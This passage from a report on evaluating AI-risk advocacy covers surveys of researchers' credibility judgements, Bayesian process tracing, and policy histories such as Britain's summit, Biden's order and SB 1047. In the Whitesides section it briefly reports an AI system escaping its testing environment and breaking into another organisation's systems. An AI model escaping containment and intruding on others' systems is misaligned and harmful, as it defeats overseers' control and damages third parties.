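The readers should answer the questions about moderates a few days later, because an immediate comparison would bias the results toward a positive flank effect. The pollster should also publish in advance what would count as harm. A 5-point fall in support for a moratorium among people who read about the march should count, but a fall in PauseAI's popularity alone should not, since disruptive protesters become less popular in almost every experiment.

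## Measuring credibility losses among researchers, officials and the public

Spinellis called the pause letter hypocritical, but in the same post he wrote that it "correctly identifies a number of risks," including misinformation and loss of control. He believed much of the warning but distrusted the motives behind it. A survey would need separate questions about AI's dangers and about the letter to record both views.

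People who say that a warning cost the cause its credibility could mean a fall in any of four things, which an evaluator has to measure separately:

| What might fall | A question that would show it | Behavior that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the claim | How likely is AI to cause human extinction? | Researchers choose other problems to work on |
| Trust in the speaker | Is this group well informed, and is it honest? | Officials stop reading its briefings |
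| Willingness to join | Would you sign a public warning, or work with people who have signed one? | More of the people whom organizers invite decline |
| Trust in others with similar concerns | Do you trust AI safety researchers who have signed nothing? | Those researchers find it harder to get meetings, jobs or funding |

Someone who says that Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes made the whole field look unhinged is describing the spillover in the last row, where the op-ed harms people who had no part in it. Colleagues who share Yudkowsky's fears have an obvious reason to complain, since they would lose credibility over an article they couldn't stop. But hardly anyone measures this effect. A pollster would have to ask, both before and after the op-ed appeared, about people most respondents have never heard of. The effect is also likely to be smaller than the effect on Yudkowsky's own reputation,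 so detecting it takes a much larger survey.

### What happens when scientists take sides

The closest experiments are about subjects other than AI. In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked more than 1,200 American adults to read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and a single Facebook post by him. One of the researchers describes the study in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* The six versions of the post ranged from plain information to support for specific policies, according to Climate Access' *Does Engagement in Advocacy Hurt the Credibility of Scientists?* ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* reports that five of the six did no harm to the credibility of Wilson or his colleagues, the exception being a post that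 called for more nuclear power plants.

Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, found a much larger loss. The scientific journal *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. The following summer, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans, told a random half of them about the endorsement, and told the rest about the journal's new page design. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on the 3,885 participants who preferred either Biden or Donald Trump:

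| Belief | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13 | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 |

All four falls among Trump supporters are statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters is. Trump supporters also acted on their distrust. When Zhang offered participants articles about how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants, 37 percent of Trump supporters in the control group asked for *Nature*'s. The share was 14 percentage points lower among those who knew of the endorsement. Zhang found little evidence that the endorsement changed participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

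The bottom half of the table is a rare measurement of a spillover. It was between 15 and 25 percent as large as the damage to *Nature* itself. An experimenter who wants to detect an effect of *d* standard deviations needs about

*n = 2 × 2.8²/d²*

people in each group. That is 22 people for the fall of 0.85 in trust that *Nature* is well informed, but about 930 for the fall of 0.13 in trust that US scientists are. The spillover is also easy to lose in an average. Across both camps, trust that US scientists are well informed fell by only about 0.02 standard deviations, because Biden supporters outnumbered Trump supporters in the sample and moved slightly the other way.

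Zhang explains the difference from Kotcher's result using a scale devised by the climate scientist Simon Donner. On that scale, scientists take more risk when they urge people to use a political tactic, such as voting for a candidate, than when they support a policy. Wilson supported policies, while *Nature* told readers how to vote, which probably explains part of the difference. *Nature* is also famous enough for people to see it as representing science, whereas nobody had heard of Wilson. Kotcher's experiment was less precise, too. With about 200 readers for each post, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a spillover nearly twice as large as the one Zhang found. According to *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), Donner welcomed Kotcher's findings but warned scientists not to take them as a "green light" to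 say anything they liked.

Kotcher's study applies better to the pause letter, which asked for a policy and endorsed no candidate. Zhang's would apply better to an AI safety group that backs candidates, or to any warning about AI once the subject divides the parties. Zhang also found that Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure *Nature* had made one. By the same logic, a cautious academic might lose more trust by issuing a warning than Yudkowsky, who had been saying such things for years, lost by writing the *TIME* op-ed. But Zhang surveyed people only once, so we don't know how long these losses last.

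*Controversy matters* (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) studied how one scientist's advocacy affects the credibility of scientists as a whole. It compared a scientist who only gave information with one who proposed an uncontroversial solution and one who proposed a controversial solution. An experimenter could adapt this design to AI by having the same researcher warn of extinction and propose either nothing, independent safety tests, or a ban backed by airstrikes. Participants would then rate the credibility of AI safety researchers in general. With 1,000 people in each group, the experimenter could detect a spillover as small as the one Zhang found.

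### AI researchers before and after the letters

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group mainly concerned with existential risk, surveyed AI researchers before and after the events of 2023. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) ran from 12 June to 3 August 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The group contacted about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and 17 percent responded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the next survey, in October 2023. For that one, the group contacted people who had published in six conferences and journals, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 percent.

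| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 15.7% (149 people) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% (1,321 people) |
| Probability that human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same | Median 10%, mean 20.5% (162 people) | Median 10%, mean 19.4% (661 people) |
| Probability that future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | Not asked | Median 5%, mean 14.4% (655 people) |
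| Probability that the long-run effect of AI that outperforms people at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | Median 5%, mean 14% (559 people) | Median 5%, mean 9% (2,704 people) |

The medians didn't move, but the letters may still have persuaded AI researchers or put them off. Only 149 people answered the main extinction question in 2022, and their answers varied widely. The margin of error on the change in the mean is about 3.8 points, so the true change could be anywhere from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 4. A change would have been reliably detectable only if it were at least about 5.4 points, or a third of the original estimate.

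The last row could be evidence that the letters hurt. The share of researchers who gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome fell from 48 to 38 percent, too large a drop to attribute to sampling error. The letters may have made the idea seem disreputable. But the mean answer to that question was also 9 percent in 2016, so the 2022 figure may be the outlier. And if researchers had become more dismissive of extinction, their answers to the questions directly about it should have fallen too.

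Critics have objected to the wording of both surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking researchers for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. Grace and colleagues themselves cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the question was asked. This is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement of the danger. It matters less when comparing 2022 with 2023, because the repeated questions were worded the same way in both years.

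The surveys could detect a large enough change of opinion. In 2022, researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. A year later, that date had moved up to 2047. The new models had evidently impressed the researchers, but their estimates of the chance of extinction hardly changed.

### How opinion can shift while the median stays the same

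The median is the middle answer, so it moves only if some answers cross the middle. In 2022, a quarter of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a 0 percent chance. If a letter had persuaded all of them to say 2 percent, the median would still have been 5 percent.

Suppose that before a letter, 45 of 100 researchers put the chance of extinction at 1 percent, 10 put it at 5 percent and 45 put it at 20 percent. The median is 5 percent, and three quite different outcomes would leave it unchanged after the letter.

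Suppose that before an open letter is published, doubtful researchers put the risk from AI at 1 percent and worried researchers put it at 20 percent. If the letter frightens 20 of the doubters into saying 20 percent and irritates 20 of the worried researchers into saying 1 percent, 40 people have changed their minds, but the median and mean are the same as if nobody had.

In the remaining scenario, the letter does only harm, turning 20 worried researchers into doubters and moving nobody the other way. There are now 65 doubters, and a survey that everyone answered would give a median of 1 percent. But suppose 40 of the 65 are so tired of the subject that they delete the invitation. The survey then gets 25 answers of 1 percent, 10 of 5 percent and 25 of 20 percent. The median is again 5 percent, and the mean falls only from about 10 percent to 9.6 percent.

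We can't tell from the AI Impacts surveys which of these happened. Grace and colleagues checked whether the mix of respondents had changed. Researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as the full sample, so adding four more venues probably made little difference. The invitations described the topic vaguely, as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting people with strong views. But they also included links to earlier surveys and some of the organizers' names and affiliations, and by then the surveys were well known. Dietterich was one of the 20,000 or so researchers in the pool. If others who share his objection ignored the invitation, the survey missed some of the most skeptical researchers.

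Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare people who responded with people who didn't. Researchers in industry were 61 percent as likely to respond as the average, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely. These traits had little connection with respondents' opinions, which is reassuring, although nobody knows the opinions of those who didn't respond. The survey is less useful for testing Hoffman's claim that the signatories had lost credibility with AI developers, because it underrepresents people who work at companies.

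Who answers a survey can affect its results more than any open letter does. Kestin and Soares asked the audience at their 2026 Harvard event a slightly altered version of the main extinction question. Before the talk, the mean answer was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The later date and altered wording may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from who chooses to attend a talk about extinction.

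These questions measure only belief in the claim. Grace and colleagues came closer to measuring trust in their 2023 survey, when they asked 671 researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research. Eleven percent said "almost entirely" and 44 percent said "to a large extent." These answers are weak evidence of distrust in the people issuing warnings, because respondents may have been thinking of laypeople rather than experts such as Geoffrey Hinton. Grace and colleagues also give no figure from before the letters for comparison.

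### Surveys published since 2025

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) dislike asking researchers for probabilities, so in *What are AI researchers worried about?* they asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4 percent named existential risk, 5.1 percent named hype, and 10.6 percent named malicious use, the largest category. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the "AI safety" focus on speculative, long-term dangers.

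The finding is useful, but it doesn't contradict the median of 5 percent. A researcher can think there is a 5 percent chance of extinction and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. The 3.4 percent also depends on the team's decision to put loss of control, advanced AI and disempowerment in separate categories. Adding those would bring the total to at most 10.4 percent.

The paper came out in March 2026, but the survey ran in June and July 2024. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online, and about 5 percent completed it. Nobody had asked the same question before the letters, so the result can't show whether warnings about extinction made researchers more or less worried about it. Researchers' worries did vary with what they expected from the technology. Among those who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 2 percent named hype as a worry, compared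 with 10 percent of those who didn't. A warning that seems overdue to the first group may therefore look like advertising to the second.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least concerned about catastrophe. This could mean that advocates would win experts over by explaining those ideas, or that people who already worry about catastrophe are the ones who read about it.

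Two newer projects give much more alarming numbers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. They judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10 percent chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in May and June 2026, the median expert on the institute's panel gave a 62 percent chance that AI would cause a major harm event by 2050. The institute's median superforecaster, someone with a record of accurate predictions, gave a 70 percent chance.

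Neither result shows that experts now agree with the pause letter. In the first study, "catastrophic" could mean a financial loss of $100 billion. The second counted any event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. Someone could expect events like these and still think extinction absurd. Both studies also differ from the AI Impacts surveys in their questions and participants, so an evaluator can't combine the figures to show a trend.

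### Were the letter's critics ever on its side?

The best-known academic attack on the pause letter came from Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The letter had cited "Stochastic Parrots", their 2021 paper about the dangers of large language models. Two days after the letter became public, they replied that they agreed with several of its recommendations, such as watermarking AI-generated media, and had proposed them in their own paper, Fox Business reported. They complained that talk of "powerful digital minds" overshadowed these ideas. *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, argues that the harms of AI are already here, that people and companies cause them, and that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labor practices.

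Other critics attacked the letter's backers and its signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reported that the Musk Foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor. It also repeated a report that the letter had carried fake signatures for Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

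The institute began verifying new signatures. Tegmark rejected the charges about Musk and OpenAI, and told Reuters that both the short-term and long-term dangers of AI should be taken seriously. He also said that citing researchers meant only that they supported the sentence citing them, not the whole letter. This is a fairly good answer to the charge of misrepresentation, but not to the charge that a letter about digital minds draws attention away from exploited workers, which is a dispute about priorities.

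These four researchers never supported the letter, so none of this shows that it lost their support. Their statement said they weren't surprised to see such a letter from the Future of Life Institute, but were dismayed that so many computing professionals had signed it. If they thought less of those colleagues afterward, they lost trust in the signatories, not in the institute. Spinellis is harder to judge because a single blog post can't show what he thought of the institute a month earlier.

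A critic counts as a loss only if they were more trusting, or more willing to cooperate, before the letter. An evaluator can check this for prominent critics by reading what they had written by then. For everyone else, the number of attacks is a poor guide to lost trust. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 researchers trust the institute before a letter. Fifty of the other 700 then publish angry articles about the letter, and the press reports a backlash, but these 50 didn't trust the institute to begin with. Meanwhile, without anyone writing about it, 60 of the 300 lose their trust and 20 of the 700 gain some, so trust falls from 30 to 26 percent.

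### Other reasons to distrust the people who warn about AI

FTX collapsed between AI Impacts' 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the collapse could explain any fall in researchers' trust between them. AI Impacts thanks the FTX Future Fund for encouraging the 2022 survey, but says the fund never paid for it because FTX went bankrupt. Many other groups that study AI risk had similar ties to Sam Bankman-Fried's money. The OpenAI board crisis can't have affected either survey, because the second closed on 24 October 2023 and the board dismissed Altman on 17 November. It could have affected the answers that O'Donovan and colleagues collected the following summer.

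Failed predictions may also reduce credibility. People who are told that AI will soon transform the world may reasonably stop listening if the promised date passes with no sign of it. But people who worry about AI haven't always been poor forecasters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts of how AI would do in 2025 on tests of its ability to do AI research were mostly accurate. This is little evidence of whether they are right about extinction. But because some worried forecasters did well, an evaluator who blames missed forecasts for a loss of trust should name the forecast and the people who made it.

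These causes would leave different patterns in survey data:

| Cause | When trust should fall | Who should lose most trust |
|---|---|---|
| FTX's collapse | From November 2022 | Effective altruists and groups that FTX funded |
| Pause letter | From the end of March 2023 | The Future of Life Institute and the signatories |
| OpenAI board crisis | From mid-November 2023 | The directors who dismissed Altman, and people associated with them |
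| A missed forecast | When the predicted date passes | The forecaster |

A single survey question about trust in "people who warn about AI" could not distinguish the effect of FTX's collapse from that of the March 2023 pause letter, which Yoshua Bengio signed. If researchers had turned against effective altruists by February 2023 but still trusted Bengio in April, FTX would be the better explanation. A fall in their trust in Bengio between February and April would make the letter a more likely cause.

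### Why gains are easier to see than losses

Lost credibility is harder to count than support, which shows up in signatures, donations and email addresses. People who stop listening to an organization usually leave no record and have no reason to announce it. The Future of Life Institute knows that 31,000 people signed its letter, but not how many readers decided the institute wasn't serious and never opened another of its emails.

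Zhang's experiment shows that a loss of credibility can be hard to notice. The Trump supporters who passed over *Nature*'s article picked another source, or none, without complaining to the journal. Zhang detected the loss only because a control group showed how many would otherwise have chosen *Nature*. Outside an experiment, the journal might have seen slightly fewer visitors and attributed the drop to something else.

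A group that invites 500 researchers to sign a statement should record how many decline, how many don't reply, and how many of the people in each category signed its previous statement. If 60 percent of earlier signatories sign again, compared with 80 percent the time before, the group may be losing credibility with them, even if newcomers make the new list longer. Some people will decline because they dislike the new text, so the group should ask everyone who declines why.

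Officials are especially hard to study because few of them answer surveys and most are polite, even in meetings that lead nowhere. One option is an experiment on what they read. A researcher who signed the pause letter could send the same briefing to 2,000 legislative staff and mention the signature in a random half of the emails. If about 20 percent normally click through to the briefing, the researcher could detect a difference of about 5 percentage points. To test whether the letter also affects how staff respond to researchers who didn't sign it, one of those researchers could send a similar briefing that mentions the letter in half of the emails and an unrelated news story in the other half.

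### A panel that could find the losses

The most direct way to find people who have lost trust is to question the same people repeatedly. The precision of such a panel depends on how many people change their answers. If a share *s* of *n* panel members switch sides between two surveys, the smallest net change that the panel can reliably detect is about

*2.8 × √(s/n)*

Surveying the same 2,000 researchers before and after the event can reliably detect a net change in trust of 2 percentage points if 10 percent of them switch their answers. With two separate samples of 2,000, the change would have to be more than 4 points if half of the researchers trusted the group.

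Each survey should cover all four parts of credibility and ask about groups by name: the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, MIRI, PauseAI, and university researchers who work on AI safety but have signed nothing. It should ask about safety staff at AI companies separately from the companies themselves, because that distinction has mattered more since the November 2026 statement against Anthropic. It also needs a comparison group, such as climate scientists, to show whether people are losing trust in experts in general. To address Dietterich's objection, the survey could begin with O'Donovan's open question and leave questions about the probability of extinction until the end.

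An evaluator could build on existing surveys. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed its panel nine times and could add a few questions about trust, although people who regularly forecast AI risks may not be typical of the field. In 2022, AI Impacts resurveyed researchers who had taken part in its 2016 survey or a similar one in 2019. They answered before ChatGPT's release, FTX's collapse and the letters. If they agreed to take part again, an evaluator could see which individuals had changed their estimates since then, but not how much they trusted anyone at the time.

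People who stop answering can still distort a panel's results. Suppose 300 of 1,000 members say in the first survey that they would sign a warning about extinction. By the second, 200 have dropped out, and 240 of the remaining 800 would sign. The figure is 30 percent both times, but the true second figure for all 1,000 members could be anywhere from 24 percent, if none of the dropouts would sign, to 44 percent, if all of them would.

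The organizer can narrow that range by checking whether people who were doubtful in the first survey dropped out more often than the rest. Grace and colleagues found in a pilot that offering $50 raised the response rate substantially, so the organizer could also pick 100 dropouts at random, offer each considerably more, and ask only whether they would sign.

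## Tracing an episode's influence on policy

Britain held only one AI safety summit in 2023, and President Biden signed one executive order on AI that October. An evaluator who wants to know whether the open letters led to either can't calculate a margin of error from a single event, as a pollster can from thousands of responses. Adding similar events helps little, because governments rarely hold summits about a new technology, and the leaders, companies and public fears differ each time.

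Teles and Schmitt (2011), in *The elusive craft of evaluating advocacy*, compare a good evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who has to reach conclusions from incomplete information. A campaign can fail for years before it succeeds, and a tactic that worked once may not work again because opponents learn. A later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review quotes their view that evaluating advocacy is "a form of trained judgment" and not a scientific method, but argues that evaluators can be more rigorous.

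Process tracing adds some discipline to the judgment. The evaluator lists the plausible explanations for a law or summit and writes down what evidence each should have left in documents and people's memories before looking for it. Several explanations can be true together. For example, a prime minister might call a summit because of a letter, a meeting and a new chatbot.

### Hoop tests and smoking guns

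A hoop test checks a condition that must hold if a claim is true. For example, if the one-sentence statement of 30 May 2023 first brought the danger of extinction to the attention of Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, he can't have discussed it earlier. That claim fails the test because he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and the government's account of the meeting lists "existential threats" among the risks they discussed.

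A more modest claim is that the statement helped persuade Sunak to hold a summit. This claim passes a hoop test, because he announced the summit on 7 June, eight days after the statement came out. Passing the test is weak support, since the pause letter, GPT-4 and the meeting of 24 May also came before the announcement.

A smoking gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the claim were false. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a good example. Some of the transparency rules in the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, match SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, almost word for word. Two teams are very unlikely to choose the same words by chance, so the California law must have influenced the federal draft, either directly or through similar laws in New York and Illinois.

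A smoking gun for an open letter's influence might be an email in which a senator's aide asks for a new clause "because of the letter." According to BetterEvaluation, failing to find a smoking gun weakens an explanation but doesn't eliminate it. The aides may have agreed on the clause in conversation and written nothing down.

### What a citation is worth

Suppose that a senator introduces an AI bill and cites an open letter in the press release. Before reading the release, an evaluator thought there was a 30 percent chance that the letter had influenced the bill. This starting estimate is the prior. The evaluator also judges that sponsors are three times as likely to cite a letter if it influenced them as if it didn't. Bayes' rule combines the two numbers:

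*odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio = (0.30/0.70) × 3 ≈ 1.29*

*probability after = 1.29/(1 + 1.29) ≈ 0.56*

The citation raises the probability from 30 to about 56 percent, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

Counting bills gives the same answer. If the letter influenced 30 of 100 such bills, and sponsors cite it for 60 percent of those 30 and 20 percent of the other 70, they will cite it for 18 bills that it influenced and 14 that it didn't. So the letter influenced 18 of the 32 bills whose sponsors cite it, or 56 percent, and 12 of the remaining 68, or 18 percent.

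The same arithmetic explains how hoop tests differ from smoking guns. The chances in this table are invented, and the prior is always 30 percent:

| Trace | Chance of finding it if the letter had influence | Chance if it had none | Probability of influence if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor cites the letter | 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |
| Sponsor's staff had read the letter before drafting (hoop) | 95% | 50% | 45% | 4% |
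| An aide's email attributes a clause to the letter (smoking gun) | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |

People with different priors will still disagree after seeing the same citation. If the citation is three times as likely when the letter had influence as when it didn't, a supporter who began 50 percent confident that the letter had influence ends at 75 percent, and a critic who began at 10 percent ends at 25. But they can now argue about something specific, such as whether that ratio is right.

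An evaluator also has to avoid counting one piece of evidence several times. If the senator cites the letter in a press release, a speech and an op-ed, tripling the odds for each citation would raise the probability from 30 to 92 percent. But if an aide pasted the same paragraph into all three, the second and third citations add almost no new evidence.

### When a citation is decoration

A likelihood ratio of three may be too high, because sponsors can cite a letter that didn't influence them. A senator might decide in January to write an AI bill. When a famous letter appears in March, the senator's staff might put it at the top of the press release because the Turing Award winners who signed it impress other senators. If such sponsors cite a letter 60 percent of the time when it influenced them and 50 percent of the time when it didn't, a citation raises the probability of influence only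 from 30 to 34 percent.

The office of Rep. George Whitesides gave about as clear a citation as an advocate could hope for when it wrote, in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, that the bill "responds directly to" *Pacing the Frontier*. In that July 2026 statement, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing automated AI research.

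But the first thing Whitesides' office cited was an AI system that had escaped from its testing environment the previous month and broken into another organization's systems. The bill also does less than the signatories asked for. It would have a federal center track how well AI systems can do AI research on their own. The statement may have given Whitesides the idea, or he may already have had a monitoring bill and seen the statement as a good reason to introduce it. A draft of the bill from before July would support the second explanation.

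### Britain's summit

On 29 March 2023, the day the public learned of the pause letter, the British government published a white paper on regulating AI. It proposed no new regulator and no summit, and it mentioned existential risk only briefly, as an example of an unlikely danger. Ten weeks later Sunak announced a global summit on AI safety. Something changed the government's mind in between, and there are several candidates:

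| Explanation | Trace it predicts | Public record |
|---|---|---|
| Open letters | Officials respond to a letter before they decide | Sunak said within two days of the one-sentence statement that the government was looking at the issue very carefully |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | Officials start work on such models before the letters | Ministers announced a taskforce on large AI models in mid-March |
| Company lobbying | Executives meet ministers shortly before the decision | Sunak met the heads of three leading AI companies two weeks before the announcement |
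| Private advice | Advisers propose a summit in memos or meetings | The evidence would be in government files and advisers' diaries |
| Earlier plans | Papers from before the letters mention a summit | The white paper did not |

The record counts against only the last of these. The effects of the letters and the lobbying are also hard to separate, because the three executives who met Sunak on 24 May all signed the one-sentence statement six days later. If Sunak took the statement seriously because those three had signed it, both explanations are right.

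The evidence of influence is stronger for the one-sentence statement than for the pause letter. Sunak responded to the statement publicly, announced the summit a week later, and quoted it in a speech on 26 October, shortly before the summit opened. The speech suggests that the statement gave him a respectable way to talk about extinction, although he also told people not to lose sleep over it. It isn't evidence that the statement led him to hold the summit, because he had made that decision months earlier.

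In April 2023 Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, published an essay in the *Financial Times* calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI", and in June the government made him head of its AI taskforce. The essay may have got him the job, but he had invested in AI companies for years and knew many people in the field, so ministers might have chosen him anyway. His appointment also came after the summit announcement, so it can't explain the decision to hold the summit.

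An evaluator would next need the earliest document that proposes a summit. If officials wrote it before 30 May, the one-sentence statement can't have given them the idea, though it may have helped the proposal win approval.

### Biden's executive order

The American order is easier to analyze in parts, because its many provisions have different origins. Much of it concerns discrimination, jobs, privacy and the government's own use of AI, which Biden's staff had worked on before the letters. The order explicitly builds on two earlier documents, the White House's AI blueprint of October 2022 and a federal risk management framework of January 2023.

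The provisions of Biden's order closest to the pause letter required companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and on very large computing clusters. The letter had asked governments to track powerful AI systems and large pools of computing power. It also asked for watermarking, which the order told officials to study. But Gebru and her co-authors said they had proposed watermarking in 2021, and all these ideas were already circulating among policy researchers, so Biden's staff could have found them without reading the letter.

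Private advice is better documented. *Politico* reported in December 2023 that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft the order. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the work on AI risk. If RAND's researchers supplied the reporting rules, they did more for that part of the order than any open letter did. The letters could still have made officials more willing to ask RAND for help. An evaluator could test this by finding out whether the White House first did so before or after 29 March.

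The companies also played a part. OpenAI was calling for licenses for powerful models that year, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In July, seven companies made voluntary promises to the White House about safety testing, three months before the order made some reporting compulsory.

AI itself also made an impression on the president. Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog. Reed added that Biden had watched the latest *Mission: Impossible* film, whose villain is a rogue AI, and that it gave him more to worry about. The White House may have told this story partly because it is charming, which is a reason to discount it a little.

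Nearly everyone who could say what happened has a reason to slant their account. Organizers of letters need donors and like to claim credit. Ministers would rather seem to have acted from foresight than from fear. Companies may prefer the public to think that experts, not lobbyists, persuaded the government. Opponents of a rule may exaggerate the advocates' influence to make the rule look like the work of a small, rich network. Testimony is most useful when it goes against the witness's interests, as when an organizer admits that officials had made up their minds before the letter appeared.

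President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Teles and Schmitt advise funders to care about how long a policy lasts. By that standard, the order was a small gain, however much credit the letters deserve for it.

### SB 1047 and its veto

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. It would have required companies that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan, take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, and be able to shut the model down. The bill had a clear link to AI risk advocacy, because the political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its official sponsors. But the center could have backed the bill without publishing its one-sentence statement about extinction, so the sponsorship is evidence of the center's influence but little evidence that the statement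 had any.

California's Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 that May. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz then opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed a softer version in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

A critic could argue, with some evidence, that talk of extinction sank the bill. Representative Zoe Lofgren complained to Wiener that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable ones such as misinformation. Newsom drew the same distinction at a technology conference shortly before he vetoed it, saying that he couldn't solve for everything.

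The veto message, however, suggests that Newsom didn't dismiss the whole danger as science fiction. He agreed with Wiener that California shouldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. But a veto message is a public justification, so Newsom might not have mentioned pressure from companies even if it had decided the matter.

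Lofgren's and Newsom's complaints are evidence that an association with speculative dangers can reduce support for a bill. But neither complaint was about a particular letter or op-ed, so they don't show that any one episode reduced support.

The defeat also had useful consequences for the advocates. Newsom convened a group of AI experts, and Senator Scott Wiener's office later credited the group's recommendations for new provisions in SB 53 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, July 2025). Lobbying by technology companies weakened that bill too, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), but Newsom signed it. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier models, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's. A year after SB 53 passed, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) described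 how California carries out the law as important for AI policy worldwide.

An advocate could therefore draw a line from the letters of 2023 to SB 1047, from its veto to SB 53, and from there to the wording of a federal bill. We have good evidence for the later links and little for the first. Long chains are also less certain than they feel. If there are three links, and each has a 70 percent chance of holding given the ones before, the whole chain has a probability of

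*0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34*

### Opposition that warnings may have provoked

On 6 June 2023, a week after the one-sentence statement, the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay called *Why AI Will Save the World*. He attacked people who think AI will kill everyone, and complained that some wanted restrictions as extreme as airstrikes on data centers and nuclear war. This is close to conclusive evidence that Yudkowsky's op-ed influenced the essay, directly or indirectly, because Andreessen almost certainly got the airstrikes from the op-ed or the reaction to it.

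The op-ed gave Andreessen, a powerful opponent of AI regulation, something to quote, but it probably didn't cause his opposition. His firm, which later fought SB 1047, had invested in AI companies that regulation might hurt, so he would have had that reason to object even without Yudkowsky's op-ed.

The same problem arises with political spending. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political campaign group with more than $100 million behind it. The group said it wanted to prevent a patchwork of state AI laws. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who had sponsored that state's AI safety bill. This evidence ties the opposition to bills that would have bound the companies. Technology companies also fight privacy bills, even though supporters of those bills don't warn of human extinction.

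A critic who blames a letter or op-ed for this spending has to show that opponents would have spent less without it. The critic has a strong case if fundraisers quote the op-ed in messages to people who had never given money to fight AI regulation, and those people then give. If donations rise only when a legislature takes up a bill, the bill is the better explanation.

Changes of government are another confounder. According to CSIS, the federal government actively opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI because it worried about overregulation. Trump's victory in November 2024 explains most of that opposition more simply than a backlash against the warnings of 2023 would.

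### The federal bills of 2026

Bullock dates the next change of mood in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyberdefense. An article on Rep. Min's office website describes a meeting where many lawmakers voiced worry about such disclosures. In June, Trump signed an order asking companies to submit their most advanced models for voluntary review.

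By early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, none of which is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Stage | Distinctive feature | Reasons the sponsors have given |
|---|---|---|---|
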